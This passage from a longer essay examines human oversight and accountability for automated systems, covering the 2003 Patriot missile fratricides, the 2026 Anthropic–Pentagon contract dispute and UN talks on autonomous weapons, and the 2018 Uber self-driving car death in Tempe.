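In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this and that the Army had made them worse at it.

When a machine takes over routine work, operators get less practice at it. They also lose track of the wider situation, so they notice an abnormal event later and take longer to respond. After a long run of correct results, they are less inclined to check the machine's output. The job also becomes harder to learn, because an operator who might have to overrule the software needs to understand how it reaches its conclusions. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme cases that require intervention are the hardest to rehearse.

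The Army had acted as though automation reduced the need for expertise. After 1991 it cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Instructors largely drilled operators in a fixed sequence and certified them once they could carry it out. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that crew members need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system kept moving them on before then. As a result, operators failed in the same unanticipated cases as the software. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

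*Machine Failing* is more doubtful than Hawley that better operators would have helped. It argues that the identification failures left crews too little time and information to overrule the computer. It finds the deeper fault in the development process, because the Army and Raytheon, the manufacturer, learned what operators needed only when it was too late to change the design. Hawley makes the same criticism of the process, so they disagree mainly about how much more skilled operators could have done in 2003.

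The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no good way to identify the aircraft in a minute, but an expert might have doubted the classification enough to hold fire for part of that minute. In the second shootdown, the director needed to know what would happen when the launchers went to ready. A clearer display or better training could have provided that knowledge, but more time might not have.

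### Whether anyone decided to shoot

Scharre counts humans as "in the loop" for both engagements. This is correct on the do-nothing test, because each launch needed a human act, but we can learn little from it about the quality of the decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but their training and the display pointed almost entirely toward firing. Douer and Meyer's measure is zero for an operator who always follows the machine's classification, and this crew had learned to do roughly that. For the F/A-18, the person who released the missile apparently thought the act was a preliminary step. Requiring a human act doesn't add human judgment to a shot if the person doesn't know that the act will fire the weapon.

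It may still have been possible to save White after the launch. Stearns's *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2008), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over White's death, records Raytheon's argument that the director could have ordered the missiles to destroy themselves at any time before impact. The company cited a letter from a US naval commander to support this. It also argued that an AWACS radar aircraft was correctly tracking the jet as friendly. Raytheon had an obvious interest in blaming the operators, but an Army board also concluded that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew for certain they had engaged the F/A-18.

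Scharre makes a better case for the human role by pointing to what people did between shots. They noticed the system's errors and halted it, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have gone on destroying friendly aircraft. That seems right, particularly for the Tornado's misclassification, which could have recurred. But the useful decisions came from commanders who had hours or days to think, and their first remedy, the standby procedure, led to the misunderstanding that killed White.

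### Who answered for it

Nobody faced charges or discipline for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

The F/A-18 case was less clear. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman then told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Commanders may have rejected the recommendation, or the spokeswoman may not have counted a reprimand as discipline. Either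 way, the director came close to being a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures in design and training. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon for negligence and breach of warranty, among other claims. She did not sue the Army, and NBC News' *Widow of Navy pilot sues over missile error* explains that the military is immune from most lawsuits by service members and their families. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of and the government didn't.

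No court decided whether Raytheon met those conditions. Raytheon argued that the Army knew the Patriot's limits and deployed it anyway, and that the system's operators could have prevented the accident. The Secretary of the Army claimed that details of the Patriot's identification software and rules of engagement were state secrets. In December 2008 Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without the secret material, so the family recovered no damages through that ruling. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not mention compensation for the families of the Tornado's crew.

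### What changed

In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This made human approval a requirement for every launch. It also effectively removed the Patriot from the war, and the coalition was fortunate that no more ballistic missiles came. As of 2017, Hawley wrote, the Air Force still held that authority.

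The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. This serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, without the ambiguity about what "ready" means. The British review recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's equipment could fail.

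Training changed less than the equipment. Crews now practise cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But training did not become much longer, and crew members still moved on before they were proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. Under Weapon Safe, someone must consent to the shot, but an operator who has learned only the drill may consent to whatever the screen shows.

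## The 2026 disputes over weapons that fire without a human decision

After the shootdowns of 2003, the US military could put a required human back into the Patriot because it owned the system and wrote the procedures. Two disputes in 2026 concerned whether anyone outside a military can impose such a requirement. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to impose one through its contract terms with the Pentagon. At the United Nations, a group of governments wanted a treaty to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Neither attempt has succeeded so far.

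### How the contract talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon worked under those terms without calling them a security risk, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

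That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

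Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Pentagon instructions had linked to sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

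Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

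### Unreliable models or a vendor's veto

Anthropic's argument for limits on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from how the models behave, including their failure modes, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This argument would no longer apply if later models became reliable enough. Part of the argument on surveillance would still apply, because Anthropic also held that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

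The Pentagon's case was about authority, with Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may decline the government's business but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and keeps control over lawful uses of it. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, which would mean the two sides were arguing over who could forbid uses that neither planned.

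Thayer has a point. The Pentagon's own definitions leave some cases unclear, so a commander might have to work out whether a drone swarm hunting a scattered tank formation counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". But that uncertainty would be legal, and it wouldn't affect whether the weapon could fire. Anthropic can't see how the military uses a deployed model, alter the model or shut it down. If a unit had connected Claude to a weapon and let it choose targets, nothing in the contract, including the clause requiring a human, would have stopped the weapon from firing.

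Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time for authorisation if it wanted an exception to a red line. An executive who has to approve an operation by phone is a required human, but is badly placed to decide, with no view of the battlefield and no position in the chain of command. The Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement, but it could have done so by buying from another company, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many other vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that the judge in California made the same point in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude".

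In court, the government relied more on the argument that AI models are opaque. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reported that Justice Department lawyers called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot assess them as it would hardware. Two appeals judges raised similar concerns at a hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and the other called it "a fundamental black box".

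Anthropic would agree with much of the argument about opacity, but it concluded that a person should stay involved in decisions to kill, while the government concluded that it needed a vendor it could trust. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity does little to explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Opacity is also just as strong a reason not to let a competitor's model choose targets.

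### What the courts decided

The court rulings in this dispute concern retaliation, procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk". None of the courts has ruled on whether a weapon needs a human to approve its attacks.

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. One, from 2010, let the company sue in a federal trial court in California. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

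Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction against the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and had no power to make contractors cut all ties with the company. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority.

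Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. It could presumably choose one that puts no limits on autonomous weapons, so even a complete win for Anthropic would not require a human decision before any weapon fires.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority held that neither word implies bad intent, so a company's actions can make it a supply-chain risk whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She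 warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

If Henderson is right about the consequences, the ruling discourages vendors from requiring a human by contract. A vendor that asks for such a clause could lose its other Pentagon work as well as the sale. After the designation, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has made a similar argument in asking the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises it as a warning that the Pentagon could punish American companies for refusing its demands.

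Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal the August ruling. Both sides had already agreed to pause the government's earlier appeal against the injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

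Anthropic's win in California did not restore its Pentagon business. In early September Michael said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it three weeks later.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. The part of the contract that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

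The word "wherever" ties the clause to existing policy, and Directive 3000.09 has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. The clause therefore does not create a required human. It could still give OpenAI a contractual complaint if the Pentagon broke its own rules. OpenAI has also said that the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force when they signed it, which would matter if the update ordered by NSPM-11 loosened the directive.

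OpenAI put more weight on a technical limit. Its models would run only on cloud servers, and the company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This limit probably rules out a drone that uses OpenAI's model to pick targets after losing its radio link. It is less of a barrier to server software that assigns targets to many drones over working links, which is where CSIS expects more of the lethal decisions to happen. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the Pentagon's business.

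### The rolling text

Countries have argued for more than a decade about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, maintains a draft called the *Rolling text* (2025). The version dated 18 December contains wording that the group had provisionally agreed, none of which is final until the whole text is agreed.

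The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. A Harpy sent to attack any radar in an area would therefore probably qualify, as would a Patriot in automatic mode, whose operator is only a backup. The word "combination" might also cover software that directs separate drones, which the Pentagon's definition arguably misses. The experts have kept the option of excluding some types of weapon later.

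The text would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and any use of one whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should do this through measures such as these:

- A responsible chain of command runs the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits apply to the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
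- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or deactivate itself.

Most of this concerns decisions made before launch. The third measure requires a human, but only for changes to the mission. The fourth does not guarantee a backup human, because a self-destruct timer could satisfy it. No measure clearly requires a person to approve each target, although states that want such a rule could argue that the human legal assessment implies one.

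The limits can still prevent much harm when nobody is watching. If a weapon picks the wrong target in 5% of its attacks, a mission of 200 attacks would include about 10 wrong ones on average, while a mission limited to 10 attacks would include 0.5. The limit doesn't make the weapon more accurate, but it gives people a chance to discover the error rate before the weapon has repeated the mistake many times.

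### Geneva, November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed starting them: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that this effort failed, although campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year.

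The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol.

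Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Under it, countries will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a report from the expert group due in 2028. Nothing in the deal requires that instrument to be binding, so the result could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

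The campaigners' disappointment is understandable, but even a binding version of the rolling text would have let weapons choose targets within set limits. Supporters of stricter rules could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

### The accountability gap

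The rolling text includes the line "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which few governments would dispute. This rules out blaming the weapon but does not establish that a person will always be to blame, and many opponents of autonomous weapons think that sometimes nobody will be.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who were surrendering. Neither the programmers nor the commander who launched it chose those victims. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the commander could not have predicted that particular attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that using such weapons is therefore unethical, because fighting a just war requires someone who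 can answer for each death.

Human Rights Watch added a legal version of this argument in 2015. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, at least in the United States, where Akiko White's case against Raytheon failed.

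The usual reply is that commanders already answer for the weapons they use. An artillery officer doesn't choose whom each shell fragment hits but is responsible for deciding to fire at that place and time. The rolling text likewise holds states and individuals responsible for "their decisions with regard to" autonomous weapons. The proposed ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would strengthen this approach, because a commander who says nobody could have known what the weapon would do comes close to admitting that they should not have launched it.

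This reply works better for reckless commanders than for careful ones. If a commander uses a well-tested weapon within its limits and it makes a rare mistake, there may be nobody to punish. But the same is true of weapons with a required human, as the Tornado shootdown showed. Sparrow's argument therefore seems to succeed only if autonomy makes such cases much more common, or worse in some other way.

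Weapons that fire without a human decision might well lead to more cases in which no one can be convicted of a war crime. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, though recklessness is enough in some courts. A commander who trusted a favourable test report usually had none of these. If an officer approved the specific target, investigators can at least ask what that officer saw and why they went ahead. If a weapon chose 50 targets over a week, the relevant decisions were made by the people who designed, tested, authorised and launched it, and each may have acted reasonably on what the others told them. Under the draft, states would have to investigate incidents that may break the law of war, and should provide training and understandable controls. That would help investigators find out who knew what, but if several people each made a modest error, none of them would be guilty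 of a crime as a result.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, so it can owe reparations for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In practice, the victims usually depend on their own government to press the claim.

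## The Uber test car death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Prosecutors held the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, responsible, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons worry that a machine's mistake could leave nobody to punish. Vasquez was a backup human with a strict duty to watch the road, and she was looking down. Uber had designed the car and its test programme to rely heavily on her attention. The company settled with Herzberg's family and faced no charges.

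### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Vasquez was alone in it, on her second lap of an 11-mile test route, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. At 9:58 p.m. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account of what followed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

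| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the path | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the path | Down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane | Down |
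| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the path | Down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; the system planned to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay on braking began | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the system planned a gentle slowdown | At the road |
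| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the system off | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, from about 350 feet away, but the system failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object. It also made no allowance for jaywalking. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking them steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

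When the system finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding, as Uber's engineers had designed it to. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or for a very abrupt onset of braking. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over, but the system didn't warn the driver that it was waiting. Uber included the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the collision less severe, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gently instead.

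The limit on how abruptly the car could brake may have mattered more than the one-second delay. At 5 m/s³, the brakes needed more than a second to build up to the permitted maximum. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, within those limits, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed only to the low or mid 30s. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have fallen to the low 20s, which gives a pedestrian a much better chance of survival.

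The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed. Herzberg would probably have been safer if Vasquez had been driving herself, even if she had been just as inattentive.

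### The last safeguard

With the factory braking off and hard braking ruled out, Vasquez was the only remaining safeguard against a hazard that Uber's system misread. Uber instructed operators to watch the road, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but the car kept driving even if they didn't. Unbuckling the seat belt switched the automated system off, so the design in effect required somebody to be strapped in, but nothing in the car checked whether that person was looking at the road.

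The NTSB described the system as intended to be Level 4, at which the person in the car has no duties. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal comment, classes it as Level 3. Vasquez's job was to supervise the car constantly, which is the driver's role at Level 2, not Level 3 or 4.

The comment also raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Nobody could have saved Herzberg by reacting in the final second, but an attentive driver would have had longer. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the next lane, and it would have stopped before reaching her if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. The NTSB estimated that a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin responding, allowing for uncertainty about when the driver would first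 have noticed her. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the streetlights bright enough to show someone crossing, although the road looks very dark in dashcam footage.

Vasquez could take over quickly when alerted. Earlier in the trip, she had control of the car three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was switching itself off. German and British law on cars that prompt the driver to take over relies on this kind of response. In the crash, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact because the system had registered the danger only a second earlier. An alarm can bring back a distracted driver only if the machine detects its own failure in time.

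### Complacency and the missing second operator

In the roughly half-hour the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the car later hit Herzberg.

The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, which researchers have also found in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. With each uneventful trip, she had a little more reason to think looking away was safe. But complacency doesn't fully explain looking at a phone or a television programme. Streaming a show involves a choice, unlike letting attention drift, and the NTSB called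 the long glance on the first lap deliberate. Complacency probably made the choice feel less dangerous than it was.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely and more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. If a second operator had looked away as often as Vasquez did, and independently of her, the road would have gone unwatched about 12% of the time (0.34²) instead of 34%. This is only an illustration, since the second operator had a laptop to look at. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it awkward to stream a show, which might have helped more than having a second person watch the road.

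Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber should have realized from this that its main safeguard was unreliable. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

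The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate means of dealing with complacency. The agency traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood.
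- Arizona's transport department oversaw automated vehicle testing too loosely. The state did not make companies apply for approval to test with a person in the car.

Visual Expert, in a detailed critique of the investigations, argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The two are compatible, because a failure can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a death. But the objection has some force, because the "probable cause" lists the person's failure first. If people are very poor at a task, a company that relies on one person to do it for hours at a time has made the failure likely.

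After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests the incompatibility had been solvable before the crash. Testing resumed nine months later on a short loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

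### A settlement and one conviction

Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, according to Vasquez's lawyers. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by settling, the company avoided a possible court precedent on liability. No civil jury divided responsibility between Uber and Vasquez, as one later did between Tesla and a driver in the Benavides case over Autopilot.

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter in March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa (Polk, 2019). Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber. Polk wrote that the video probably did not show the collision accurately, and recommended that an expert analyse what the person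 in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty that September, as reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They objected that prosecutors had let the jurors compare her with the driver of an ordinary car. Negligent homicide required a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, and they argued that she should have been compared with somebody monitoring an automated car.

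This is a good argument about how the law should treat backup humans. If reasonable people's attention wanders when a machine does the driving, a wandering mind is not a gross deviation. The argument would have helped Vasquez less than it would help a driver who had only been daydreaming, because a reasonable monitor who knows that phones are forbidden would still not use one.

The lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. Streaming records show that her account was playing the television programme *The Voice* throughout the trip. Kratter and Morrison (2022), in *Demand For Dismissal*, said that she was only listening to it, which Uber allowed, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They said she was looking at a work phone by her right knee, on which Uber required her to follow a stream of messages. Vasquez herself had told NTSB investigators that her personal phone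 was in her purse, that the work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show no such use. The change of story weakens the defence account but does not disprove it, because the streaming records do not show whether she was watching. The place where investigators believed she had put the phone was also out of the camera's view.

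LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported that the case ended without a trial in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court left the felony undesignated, so it could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. One of her lawyers told the judge that a crash had been only a matter of time without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

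### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly protect an automated system and the organisation behind it by taking the blame when the system fails. This happens because control has shifted to software, designers and managers, but people still look for someone at the controls to hold responsible. Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both stressed operator error, although badly designed controls and displays had helped cause the errors.

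Much of the Tempe case fits. Vasquez was the only person convicted. Other people decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, delay the system's own braking and remove the second operator. Each of those decisions made her lapse more likely to kill, but the people who made them faced no charges. Kratter and Morrison allege that Uber steered the police investigation to shift its liability onto her, though they were arguing for a client and no court ruled on the claim.

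The case fits the crumple zone less well on the question of control. Elish's argument is strongest when the operator had little chance of preventing the failure, as with the Patriot crew, who had a minute to identify the Tornado and no good means of doing so. Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, and she would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching the road. If she was watching the show, she was breaking a rule she knew, for her own entertainment. If her lawyers are right about the work phone, the crumple zone describes her case much better, because Uber would have required the task that distracted her.

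Blaming Vasquez also didn't protect Uber very well. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, the company closed its Tempe operation, and a federal agency published a long account of its failings. Uber did escape criminal liability and a civil judgment. Vasquez bore a real share of the responsibility, so the moral crumple zone better explains why no one else was prosecuted than why she was.

### How people divide the blame

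Experiments suggest that the public may tend to put little blame on the machine in cases like this one. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a paper released in the month of the crash, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about hypothetical collisions in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver drove, the secondary driver could override the primary driver, and the researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine.

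In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly intervened, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. People mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes. When one of the two was a machine, people blamed the machine less. The journal version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, appeared in 2020.

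Tempe matches the second kind of story, in which the machine is the primary driver and the human fails to step in. Awad and colleagues concluded that if jurors underrate the machine's share of the blame, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars, and that safety rules for shared-control cars may therefore have to come from national regulators.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado reported in 2021 that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for comparable mistakes, in both easy and difficult situations. This and the earlier result can both be true, because the 2021 study compared a car driving itself with a person driving alone. People may blame a machine more when it is the only driver and less when there is also a human to blame. If so, a company that keeps a backup human in the car may gain some protection from blame, whether or not that person makes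 the car safer.

The experiments are weaker evidence about what happened to Vasquez. Participants read short descriptions of invented crashes, while the grand jurors in her case heard testimony and asked many questions. No trial jury weighed her conduct against Uber's, and a prosecutor had cleared the company before the grand jury met.

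## Tesla's Autopilot and the Benavides verdict

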